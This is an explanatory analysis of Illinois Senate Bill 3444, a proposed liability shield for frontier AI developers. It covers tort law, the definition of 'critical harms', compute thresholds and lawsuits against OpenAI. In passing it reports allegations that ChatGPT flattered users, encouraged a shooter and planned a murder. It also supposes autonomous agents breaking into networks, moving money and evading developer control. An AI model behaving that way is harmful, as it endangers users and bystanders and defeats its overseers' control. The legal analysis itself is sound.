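# Illinois Senate Bill 3444: the proposed liability shield for frontier AI developers

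## What is Senate Bill 3444, and who pays for AI harm without it?

Illinois Senate Bill 3444 would protect developers of the largest AI models from lawsuits over certain catastrophes. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) provides that a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published two documents. The first, a safety and security protocol, describes how the company assesses and reduces the risk of such harms. The second, a transparency report, comes out with each new model and summarizes the results of the company's risk assessments. "Critical harms" are, roughly, disasters in which at least 100 people die or are seriously injured, or property damage reaches $1 billion.

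Senator Bill Cunningham, a Chicago Democrat, filed the bill on 4 February 2026. It was "an initiative of OpenAI", the company behind ChatGPT, according to *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026). It has not become law. The official record, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), ends with the bill's return to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026.

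The bill would shield frontier AI developers from liability that currently arises under tort law, the branch of civil law that lets an injured person claim compensation from whoever is legally responsible.

### What an injured person has to prove

Suppose a company makes electric heaters, and one sets fire to a customer's house. The customer sues the company for negligence, meaning a failure to take the care a reasonable company would have taken. To win, the customer must prove four things.

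The first is duty, which means the company had a legal obligation to take care toward people in the customer's position. There is rarely any doubt that a manufacturer owes this duty to its customer. It is much less clear whether the company owes anything to a stranger whose shop a customer deliberately burns down with the heater.

Next comes breach. The company must have fallen short of reasonable care, for instance by skipping an overheating test that careful manufacturers run.

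To prove causation, the person suing must show that the fire would not have happened without the skipped test, and that the link between the two is close enough for a court to think it fair to make the company pay. If a candle started the fire, the claim fails however careless the company was. In the case of the burned shop, the company will argue that the arsonist's crime broke the link.

Last, there must be damage, such as a burned house or an injured person. If a heater only smokes and then goes out, the customer has no negligence claim.

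Negligence is one of several grades of fault, and the same fire can fall under any of them:

| Grade | What the heater company did |
|---|---|
| Strict liability | It inspected every heater with proper care, but one left the factory with a cracked thermostat. It pays anyway, because the product was defective. |
| Negligence | It skipped the overheating test. |
| Recklessness | Its engineers reported that heaters were catching fire in the laboratory, and its managers knowingly shipped them regardless. |
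| Intent | Its managers wanted the house to burn, or knew that it almost certainly would. |

Under strict liability, the customer still has to prove the defect, the loss, and that the defect caused the loss, but not that the company was careless. This advantage is smaller when the complaint is about the design of every heater rather than a flaw in one, because many courts then ask whether a safer design was reasonably available. Strict liability also covers some abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives.

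Each higher level of fault is harder to prove. A customer can show a jury a cracked thermostat. Proving what the managers knew takes internal emails and testimony, and proving that an ordinary company's managers wanted a fire is nearly impossible.

### How these rules reach AI developers

No statute settles whether a developer must pay for a catastrophe that its model helped cause. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* notes that Congress has not created a liability framework for AI disasters. Illinois enacted a different AI safety law, SB 315, in July 2026, but it gives injured people no right to sue. They still rely on older law such as negligence and product liability, according to Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm* (2026).

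Legislators have proposed filling this gap by making AI companies liable to victims. In Congress, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let victims sue AI companies (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*). In Illinois, House Bill 5044 would have classed chatbots as products and made their providers strictly liable for the harm they cause. EPIC (2026), a privacy advocacy group whose model bill was the basis for HB 5044, testified for it in May. NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association, testified against it. NetChoice argued that AI outputs, unlike a faulty brake pad, are "dynamic, context-dependent and impossible to fully predict", and that Illinois's existing fraud and negligence laws already hold bad actors responsible.

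For now, claims rest on general product liability and on the common law, the rules that judges have built up case by case. In suits over chatbots, courts are working out how well those rules fit AI.

In October 2024, lawyers filed what they describe as the country's first wrongful-death suit against an AI company. The defendants included Character.AI, which runs a chatbot of the same name. Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that Character.AI has since settled, and that courts have rejected attempts by chatbot companies to rely on Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Those rulings remove one possible defense, but the settlement leaves no verdict for later courts to follow.

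OpenAI now faces most of the litigation. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). In February 2026 a California judge coordinated their case with eleven others (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re*, 2026). Five of the first eight cases were wrongful-death claims, and the people who died were aged 16 to 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026).

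The plaintiffs' arguments are the kind that could be made against the heater company. In a memorandum to the San Francisco Superior Court, their lawyers argued that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing, had failed to warn users of its dangers and had designed it defectively. The alleged defects include a memory that stores intimate details and a tendency to flatter and agree. A defendant might answer that software is not a "product". According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, courts have tended to avoid that question and ask whether a particular feature works like something product liability law already covers, such as a warning or a safety mechanism. Chambers adds that a company can win and still have to hand over its internal tests and risk assessments during the case. Those documents are important to plaintiffs who hope to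 prove recklessness.

OpenAI disputes the other parts of a tort claim. In the Raine case, it disputes causation. The company told the court that ChatGPT had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he first used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). In Florida, where a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI disputes duty. It replied that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and no duty to give a warning that might have stopped the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This is much the same as the heater company's answer to the owner of the burned shop, and a developer would probably give it first if someone used its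 model to build a weapon.

That answer is harder to give when the company had some warning. In February 2026 a shooter in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people and injured around two dozen. OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the alleged shooter's account eight months earlier, and the company had closed the account without telling the police. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that families of seven victims sued in April and that people present at the shooting filed 30 more complaints on 2 September. The newer plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but the public relations team overruled them. OpenAI denies that either public relations or the executive the plaintiffs blame was involved. The dispute affects how serious any fault would be. A company that misjudges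 an ambiguous conversation may have been negligent or just unlucky, but overriding its own experts' warning about a likely killing is much closer to recklessness.

Some plaintiffs never used the product. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, and two suits concern whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths, one for each. Both include strict liability and negligence claims. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the suit over Soelberg's death while the state courts dealt with the killing, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling settled only whether the federal case could go ahead. The suit over Adams's death is more instructive for a catastrophe, because most victims would be bystanders, as Adams was.

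State governments are also suing OpenAI. Florida filed in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The October suits mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were not, which is closer to deceptive advertising than to negligence. Iowa added a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. This count is closer than any of the chatbot deaths to the kind of event SB 3444 is meant to address.

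AI companies face many lawsuits over harm involving chatbot users, but the suits have produced little law so far. Bond counted more than 30 even before the 30 complaints filed in September. One of the more recent plaintiffs alleges that ChatGPT drew up a plan for a North Carolina woman to murder her husband, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organization, helped file four more suits in October and expects them to join the coordinated cases in California, Bernard and Hendrix reported. In August 2026, the judge in charge of those cases was still approving the team of lawyers who would lead them for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The plaintiffs' lawyers had told the court that there was a "paucity of appellate authority", meaning that higher courts had hardly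 ruled on such claims.

None of these private suits involves harm on the scale the bill covers. Even Tumbler Ridge falls well short of 100 people dead or seriously injured, so SB 3444 would not have affected the victims' claims. But the suits offer a preview of the rules a court would turn to after a much worse event.

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, gave Illinois senators a similar assessment at hearings on AI bills in April 2026. He told them that many of the early chatbot suits rely on state common law, and that such suits "absolutely are not enough, as these systems become more powerful", but supply "an essential basis for other laws that might be passed" (Schweikert, *Amid artificial intelligence explosion, lawmakers debate best path to regulate*). On this view, a legislature should build on tort law. SB 3444, which Cunningham presented at the same round of hearings, would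 have removed part of it.

### What a liability shield does

A liability shield, or safe harbor, is a rule that bars or limits legal claims against a party that has met stated conditions. Some shields cap how much a defendant can owe. Others block a whole class of claims, or block them unless the defendant's fault was especially serious.

SB 3444 belongs to this last kind. Under a similar law for heaters, a manufacturer that publishes its testing procedures and results would not have to pay for large fires unless it caused them recklessly or intentionally. If the fire was large enough, the customer with the cracked thermostat would have no claim. Neither would the customer whose heater the company didn't test for overheating, even though skipping the test was plainly careless. Only a customer who could show that managers knew of the danger and shipped the heaters anyway, or meant them to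 burn, would still have a case.

Under a liability shield, the cost of the fire stays with the people whose houses burned, their insurers if they have any, and the state, through whatever public relief it provides. The shield determines who bears a loss, and it may also affect how hard the manufacturer works to prevent one.

SB 3444 would remove strict liability and negligence claims for critical harms once a developer had met its conditions. These are the kinds of claims that the Raine family and the Soelberg plaintiffs brought. The bill also seems inconsistent with NetChoice's argument against strict liability in the same legislative session. If ordinary negligence law is the reason Illinois needs no stricter rule for AI, it is odd to remove negligence liability for the largest disasters.

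### The bill section by section

The bill is six pages long. Its liability shield is in Section 10, under the heading "Frontier model transparency", and the other sections mostly define the terms and conditions on which the shield depends. Under the bill, a "frontier model" is roughly one of the largest AI models, measured by the computing power used or money spent to train it.

| Section | Contents |
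|---|---|
| 1 | Gives the short title, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Act. |
| 5 | Defines "artificial intelligence model", "critical harm", "developer" and "frontier model". |
| 10 | Sets out the shield and its conditions, with an exception for models that closely resemble one the developer has already evaluated. Lets a developer qualify instead through European Union rules or an agreement with a US federal agency. |
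| 15 | Lists seven topics that the safety and security protocol must summarize, and allows redactions. |
| 20 | Says what the transparency report must contain, and allows redactions there too. |
| 25 | Ends the Act's application if the federal government adopts overlapping requirements. Treats a developer as compliant if it complies with another state's substantially similar framework. |

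## Which harms count as "critical harms"?

The liability shield in Section 10 covers only "critical harms", so the definition of that term in Section 5 determines which victims could lose their claims. To qualify, a harm must reach a certain size and come about in one of two ways.

A harm is large enough to count if it kills or seriously injures at least 100 people or causes at least $1 billion of "damages to rights in property". A cyberattack that hurts nobody can therefore qualify through property damage alone. Deaths and serious injuries are added together, so 30 deaths and 70 serious injuries meet the threshold.

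The bill also requires the harm to come about in one of two ways. The first is the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is conduct by the model, "with no meaningful human intervention", that would be a crime if a human did it. Only crimes that require intent, recklessness or negligence count, which excludes minor regulatory offenses for which a court can convict without proof of fault. Soliciting or helping with a qualifying crime also counts.

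In both cases, a frontier model must have "caused or materially enabled" the harm. Harm from a weapon can therefore count even if a human planned and carried out the whole attack, as long as the model gave material help. Harm from a model's autonomous conduct does not count if a human was meaningfully involved.

"Through either" should be read as applying to the deaths as well as the property damage. A lawyer might argue that it applies only to the property damage, which is nearest to it in the sentence, and that 100 deaths are enough by themselves. But the words "caused or materially enabled by a frontier model" are in the same position, so they too would apply only to property damage. It would be absurd if a ferry sinking that killed 100 passengers counted as a critical harm even when no frontier model was involved, but that reading would require it.

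### The weapons clause in press accounts

Several news reports treat weapons as a third kind of critical harm, separate from casualties and property damage. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) lists 100 deaths or serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage, "or a bad actor using AI to develop" a CBRN weapon. Tech Newsday and Gadget Review's *OpenAI Is Backing a Bill to Shield AI Companies From Catastrophic Harm* list the same three items. If they were right, developing a nerve agent with a model's help would be a critical harm even if the police seized the agent before it hurt anyone.

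The bill does not count a weapon as a critical harm in itself. Weapons appear only in the list after "through either", as one way of causing the 100 casualties or the $1 billion in damage. A nerve agent seized before it harms anyone is therefore not a critical harm.

*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) makes a different mistake. It gives the size thresholds and says the protection "includes" weapons cases, but leaves out autonomous conduct. A reader would conclude that the shield covers any AI disaster with 100 deaths. Both accounts make the shield look wider than it is, and the bill's critics have a strong enough case without that exaggeration.

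PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade site, correctly explains that the harm must reach the threshold and also occur "through one of two routes". Lawyers have read nearly identical wording in New York's RAISE Act the same way, as in Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. But the wording is easy to misread. Mowshowitz (2025), in *RTFB the RAISE Act*, quotes the New York definition in full and then describes autonomy and criminality as alternatives, when the definition requires both.

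### Six cases

The table applies the definition to six invented events. In each weapons case, assume that the model's help was material.

| Event | Large enough? | Qualifying route? | Critical harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists use a model to develop a pathogen, which kills 300 people. | Yes | Yes, a biological weapon | Yes |
| A chemical attack planned with a model injures 40 people. | No | Yes, a chemical weapon | No |
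| An AI agent breaks into company networks on its own and causes $2 billion of property damage. | Yes | Yes, autonomous conduct | Yes |
| A human hacker directs the same intrusion step by step. | Yes | No | No |
| A chemical attack planned with a model seriously injures 99 people, and then a 100th. | Only with the 100th person | Yes, a chemical weapon | Only with the 100th person |
| A model malfunctions, in a way that would not be a crime if a human did it, and 150 people die. | Yes | No | No |

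Ordinary liability rules would still apply to harms outside the definition. For example, 40 people injured in a chemical attack too small to qualify could sue the developer for negligence, whether or not it had published a safety protocol. For harms that do qualify, the shield would protect the developer only if it met the conditions in Section 10.

The two intrusions do the same damage to the same companies, but the bill would remove the victims' negligence claims only when the agent acts alone. When a hacker directs the attack, the victims keep all their claims against the developer, although it will probably argue that the hacker's crime broke the chain of causation, like the arsonist's in the heater example. When the agent acts alone, the developer has no hacker to blame and the victims have no hacker to sue.

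A developer normally benefits from showing that a user was in control, but here it would benefit from showing that its agent had acted entirely alone. The victims would look for evidence that a human was directing the agent.

Many real cases would fall in between, such as when somebody gives an agent a broad goal and leaves it to run, or approves each of its requests without reading them. The bill does not define "meaningful" intervention. If starting the agent were enough, the autonomous conduct route would cover almost nothing, since somebody starts nearly every agent. A court would more likely ask whether a human had a real part in the harmful act. It would still have to decide whether approving a request without reading it counts.

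The malfunction case depends heavily on the words "would not be a crime". Suppose a model runs a city's water treatment plant and, because of a fault no careful engineer could have foreseen, releases contaminated water that kills 150 people. A human operator who made that mistake would have committed no offense, so the deaths fall outside the definition. If instead the model failed to respond to an alarm that any competent operator would have acted on, and a human who did the same would be guilty of a crime of negligence, the 150 deaths would be a critical harm. The developer would then be better protected even though the model behaved worse.

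It is also unclear how a court should apply a test of intent, recklessness or negligence to software. Because the bill says "if committed by a human", the court does not have to decide whether a model has a mind, but it must still decide what the imaginary human knew and wanted. An agent that copies a company's customer files might be stealing them or making a backup. The court could look for a purpose in the agent's logs, or ask only whether criminal law punishes this type of act. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's article thought New York's similar wording was meant to stop companies from escaping responsibility on the grounds that an AI cannot form intent, whereas in SB 3444 the same wording would help a company escape responsibility.

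The oddest effect of the threshold is that one more injury can take away other people's claims. If 99 people are seriously injured, each can sue for negligence, but if one more person is seriously injured, all 100 face the shield. The definition sets no date for the count, so a patient whose condition worsens eight months later could change the legal position of people who have already sued. Property damage can have the same effect. Defendants usually argue that the damage was smaller than the plaintiffs say, but a developer facing $950 million in claims would have a reason to argue that it reached $1 billion.

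### Where the wording came from

Most of this definition predates SB 3444. A version appeared in SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which the state's governor vetoed. Representative Daniel Didech introduced another in February 2025 in HB 3506, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025). New York's legislature passed a third in June 2025 in the original RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025).

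| | SB 1047 (California, 2024) | HB 3506 (Illinois, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, June 2025) | SB 3444 (Illinois, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Critical harm | Critical risk | Critical harm | Critical harm |
| Casualties | "Mass casualties", with no number | More than 100 dead or seriously injured | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | 100 or more dead or seriously injured |
| Financial threshold | $500 million of damage, but not for weapons, where only casualties count | More than $1 billion, to "rights in money or property" | At least $1 billion, to "rights in money or property" | At least $1 billion, to "rights in property" |
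| CBRN weapons | Creation or use | Creation and release | Creation or use | Creation or use |
| Cyberattacks | Separate route, for critical infrastructure | Separate route | No separate route | No separate route |
| Human role in autonomous conduct | "Limited" oversight, intervention or supervision | "Limited" intervention | "No meaningful" intervention | "No meaningful" intervention |
| Crimes that count | State Penal Code crimes of intent, recklessness or gross negligence | The same grades of fault, under the Illinois Criminal Code | The same grades of fault, under New York's penal law | Any "criminal offense" of intent, recklessness or negligence |
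| Other routes | Other grave harms of comparable severity | Evading the control of the developer or user | None | None |
| Purpose | Duties on developers | Duties on developers | Duties on developers | Immunity for developers |

SB 3444's definition most resembles the one in New York's RAISE Act, down to the phrase "through either". The New York State Senate's original text, introduced in March 2025, referred to a model acting with "limited human intervention". By June this had become "no meaningful human intervention", which is the wording SB 3444 uses.

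The choice of which earlier bill to follow matters in the case of the hacker who directs an intrusion step by step. HB 3506 listed cyberattacks separately, so its definition could have covered that attack. SB 1047 could have covered it too if the target was critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, because its definition included a model "providing precise instructions" for such an attack. SB 3444 has no separate category for cyberattacks, so the attack falls outside its definition and the victims keep their claims.

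Three differences from the New York text make SB 3444's definition broader. It uses ordinary "negligence" instead of "gross negligence", which is a more serious lapse, so more accidents can qualify. The crime can be any "criminal offense", not tied to a particular state's code, which leaves room for offenses under federal law or another state's law. SB 3444 also lacks New York's rule for harm inflicted by a human, such as a terrorist using a chatbot. Under that rule, the harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the human's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The only change that may narrow the definition is the omission of New York's reference to "money".

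These changes would have had the opposite effect in New York, because the earlier bills used their definitions to impose duties. SB 1047 would have required developers to include a way to shut down their models and to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, and it would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing one. The June 2025 RAISE Act contained a similar ban, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. HB 3506 would have required developers to publish and follow a safety protocol and pay for an outside audit every year.

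A broader definition gives developers more to guard against under a law of that kind, but under SB 3444 it takes claims away from more victims. The safety protocol under Section 15 partly offsets this. The protocol must also address the risk of critical harm, so a broader definition gives the developer more to assess, though only a developer that wants the shield has to do this work.

HB 3506 and the RAISE Act also provided that their duties did not limit "any rights or remedies" under other law. HB 3506 added that, in a negligence case, the quality of a developer's safety protocol and the developer's adherence to it would be "relevant but not conclusive" in deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. This is probably the clearest contrast with SB 3444, since HB 3506 came from the same state a year earlier. A good protocol could help a developer defend itself under HB 3506,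 whereas meeting SB 3444's conditions would defeat the claim outright if the harm was a critical one.

Mowshowitz, who supported New York's RAISE Act, read its definition of critical harm as a robust way of saying "if you trigger this provision you screwed up". That was a fair description, because the act counted harm caused by a human attacker only if the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced it. SB 3444 kept most of the definition but dropped that condition, and used the definition to set which harms its immunity would cover.

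### What the text leaves open

SB 3444 does not define "materially enabled." Suppose trained chemists ask a model to tidy up a recipe they found in a library, then kill 200 people with the product. Without a definition, it is unclear whether the model materially enabled the attack.

The earlier bills contained several tests for this. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early version of SB 1047 covered harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access" to the model. The final version excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which would probably have excluded the library recipe. Under HB 3506, the test was whether the developer's activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely" for the attacker to cause the harm. An Illinois court applying SB 3444 could borrow one of these tests, but the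 bill would not require it to.

Victims might lose little if the court chose a very loose test, because a developer whose model barely helped already has a good causation defense. The difficult cases are those where the model saved the attackers a few weeks or corrected one important mistake. To qualify for the shield in those cases, the developer must show that its model materially enabled the attack, but to win on causation, it would prefer to show that the model made no difference. It can argue both in the alternative, but success with the first argument makes the second harder to believe.

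"Serious injury" has no definition either. It is unclear whether the term covers a night in the hospital for smoke inhalation, lasting psychological trauma, or an infection that has yet to produce symptoms. The RAISE Act and HB 3506 also left it undefined, but the omission matters less there. A company preparing for a nerve agent attack does not need to know whether 95 or 105 of the victims would count as seriously injured. In a lawsuit under SB 3444, that difference could decide whether any of them has a negligence claim. The developer would argue for a broad definition, and some victims would have to argue that others were not seriously injured.

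The property threshold is harder still, because "damages to rights in property" may or may not include purely financial loss. Consider three ways in which an AI agent might cost people $1.2 billion:

- It transfers the money out of their bank accounts. This probably counts, since an account holder has a legal right to the balance. A lawyer for the victims would point out that HB 3506 and the RAISE Act both referred to "money or property" and that SB 3444 does not.
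- It takes a payment network offline, and shops lose $1.2 billion in sales. This probably doesn't count, because a shop has no property right in sales it has yet to make.
- It causes an accident that wipes $1.2 billion off a company's stock market value. The shareholders still own the same shares, but the shares are worth less. The text gives no clear answer.

New York's legislature later dealt with the last of these in its amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, under which a fall in the value of equity does not count as damage to property. Both that law and Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, define property as "tangible or intangible". SB 3444 has neither provision. If a financial loss falls outside the definition of critical harm, the victims keep whatever claims they already had, but these may not be worth much, because American courts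 often reject negligence claims for financial loss when there is no injury or damage to property.

The last uncertainty is whether damage from separate incidents can be added together to reach the threshold. Suppose an agent carries out 50 unrelated intrusions over two years, each causing $20 million of damage. None comes close to the threshold alone, but together they reach $1 billion. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the frontier AI safety laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois have a lower casualty threshold, of more than 50 people, and count only harm from "a single incident". SB 3444's definition refers to harm that "a frontier model" causes, without limiting it to one event or period of time.

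There is some support for counting each event separately. The weapons clause refers to "a" weapon, and the thresholds seem to describe a single disaster. SB 1047's cyberattack clause covered "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks", which shows that drafters could include repeated attacks explicitly when they wanted to. But a developer facing 50 lawsuits would have good reason to add the losses together to reach a threshold. If a court agreed, the 50th intrusion would extend the shield to claims by the first 49 victims, and a developer whose model caused damage repeatedly would have more protection than one whose model caused it once.

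## Which models and developers does the bill cover?

A disaster is a critical harm only if a "frontier model" caused or materially enabled it, and only a "developer" can use the shield. Section 5 of the bill defines both terms. A frontier model is an AI model that either took more than 10^26 computational operations to train or "has a compute cost that exceeds $100,000,000". News reports that give only the dollar figure omit the first criterion, under which a model that cost $60 million still qualifies if its training took enough operations.

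An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. A large AI model consists of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, computers run text through the model, measure the error in its predictions, and adjust the parameters to reduce it. Engineers usually estimate that training takes six operations per parameter for every token, which is a word or part of a word. A model that uses 1 trillion parameters on each of 17 trillion tokens would therefore need 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or about 1.02 × 10^26, which is just over the threshold.

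### What 10^26 operations cost

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) convert operations to dollars by dividing the number of operations by the number one chip completes in an hour, then multiplying by the chip's hourly price.

The Nvidia H100, a common training chip, has a top speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If an H100 averages 35% of its top speed, the upper end of the range that Denain and Wu use for the main phase of training on a similar chip, it completes about 1.25 × 10^18 operations an hour. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 80 million chip-hours. In mid-October 2026, renting an H100 cost $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price, 10^26 operations would cost about $220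 million.

The answer depends heavily on efficiency. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours. The training used about 5 × 10^26 operations, so each 10^26 took about 49 million H100-hours. The price of one-year H100 contracts also rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026).

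| Chip-hours for 10^26 operations | At $1.70 (October 2025) | At $2.35 (March 2026) | At $2.74 (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 million (the example above) | $136 million | $189 million | $220 million |
| 49 million (Grok 4) | $84 million | $116 million | $135 million |

If 10^26 operations cost $84 million, a model reaches the operations threshold first. In the other five cases, it reaches the $100 million threshold first, so it could qualify with fewer than 10^26 operations.

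Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the performance a dollar of AI chips buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Epoch's estimate of $490 million for Grok 4 is equivalent to $98 million per 10^26 operations in 2025. If that cost fell in line with the trend, it would be about $30 million in 2028 and $13 million in 2030. The dollar threshold would then cover few models that the operations threshold did not, and the operations threshold would cover models that a well-funded start-up could afford to train. The 2026 chip shortage has raised chip rental prices for now.

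The bill also does not specify which chip prices to use, and companies that own their chips pay no rental price. EconoTimes found a median advertised rate of $3.53 an hour in a week when actual transactions averaged far less, a difference of more than $60 million over 80 million chip-hours.

### Which models pass in 2026

There is no exact count, because most leading companies do not publish how much computing power they use. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2026 and about 30 (plausibly 10 to 80) by the start of 2027. The first such model was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch picks its notable models by hand, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cautions that the list is not a census.

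Epoch's estimates for individual models show which developers are near the threshold. The last column gives each model's cost at Grok 4's rate of $98 million per 10^26 operations.

| Model | Company | Operations, in units of 10^26 | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI (US) | 5.0 | $490 million |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic (US) | 1.5 | $150 million |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | 0.66 | $65 million |
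| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba (China) | 0.15 | $15 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek (China) | 0.097 | $10 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot (China) | 0.058 | $6 million |

These figures are rough. Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 estimate "speculative", meaning the true number could be up to 30 times larger or smaller. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, wrote that outside analysts placed recent models from both OpenAI and xAI above 10^26. OpenAI released GPT-5 six months before Cunningham filed the bill. If Epoch's estimate is more accurate, the model may have fallen short of both thresholds, at least on its final training run. At the October 2026 price and 35% efficiency, the same run would cost about $145 million, enough to qualify.

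OpenAI's newer models are more likely to qualify. Epoch AI put GPT-4.5 at 0.64 on the same scale and expected GPT-6, which has since come out, to use more computing power. The computing power behind frontier language models has also grown fivefold a year since 2020. According to PPC Land, Wired expected the definition to cover OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. That list is plausible, though the published estimates directly support including only xAI and, less firmly, Anthropic. For companies of this size, $100 million is a low threshold. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or more than $100 million a day, though much of that is for serving customers rather than training.

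The Chinese models in the table are well below both thresholds. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose weights (its trained parameters) anyone can download, would fall just short of 10^26 even if it had used ten times as much computing power as Epoch estimates. OpenAI's downloadable model, gpt-oss-120b, used about half as much computing power as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

SB 53, the frontier AI safety law that California enacted in 2025, uses the same operations threshold to decide which companies have safety duties. Carnegie noted that DeepSeek's models fell below it, and that models below the threshold may still pose risks. Under SB 3444, being below both thresholds would not free a developer from any duties, but it would leave the developer without the liability shield. If its model helped terrorists kill 100 people, the victims could sue it for ordinary negligence, a claim they could not bring against a larger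 company that had met the bill's conditions.

More companies would gain protection each year without any new vote, as more models exceed 10^26 operations. Epoch projects more than 200 notable models above that level by 2030. California's SB 53 requires a state department to review the law's definitions annually, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), but SB 3444 has no such review.

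### What counts as "compute cost"

A model's final training run is only part of what a company spends on computing to develop it. Before that run, the company also pays for experiments, synthetic data, failed attempts and models it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development computing in 2024, of which only 9.6% went to the final runs of released models.

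SB 3444 does not define "compute cost", so it is unclear how much research computing beyond a model's final training run counts toward the $100 million threshold. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent $141 million and $216 million respectively on research computing over a year, but final runs accounted for only 22.6% and 12.3% of those totals. Neither company would reach $100 million on its final runs alone, though either might if a court attributed most of its research spending to a single model.

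Failed training runs raise the same problem. Suppose a company spends $60 million on a run that fails, starts again, and spends $70 million on the version it releases. The released model cost $70 million or $130 million, depending on whether the failed run counts. Under SB 3444, the company would want the higher figure to help it qualify for the liability shield, whereas a company trying to avoid regulation would argue for the lower one.

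Read literally, the dollar threshold is not limited to training costs. A model that was cheap to train but became popular could reach $100 million in costs for inference, the computing needed to answer users' requests. It would then become a frontier model months after its release, too late for its developer to publish the transparency report on time. A court would probably avoid that result by reading "compute cost" as the cost of training, since the other half of the definition concerns training.

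Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for its successes, is an easier case. According to Carnegie, California's count of operations includes reinforcement learning and fine-tuning (further training to adapt a finished model). SB 3444 refers only to a model "trained using" enough operations, but reinforcement learning is training in the ordinary sense, even though much of its computing is spent generating the model's answers.

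### Fine-tuned and distilled models

The bill is harder to apply when one company fine-tunes another's model. Suppose a start-up downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, then spends $50,000 adapting it to chemistry. If the original operations count toward the start-up's total, it has arguably trained a frontier model and can seek the shield by producing two documents. If only its own operations count, it has no protection. The original developer could still claim the shield by arguing that its model materially enabled the harm.

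SB 3444 also leaves open whether the adapted model is a new model. Epoch AI counts a base model and its later variants as one. It also describes a possible compromise, raised in discussions of the European Union's AI Act, that would treat a fine-tuned version separately only if the changes significantly altered its risk. SB 3444 has no rule of this kind. The start-up's claim to have "trained" the model seems weak when another company did nearly all the work, but the bill's text does not exclude it.

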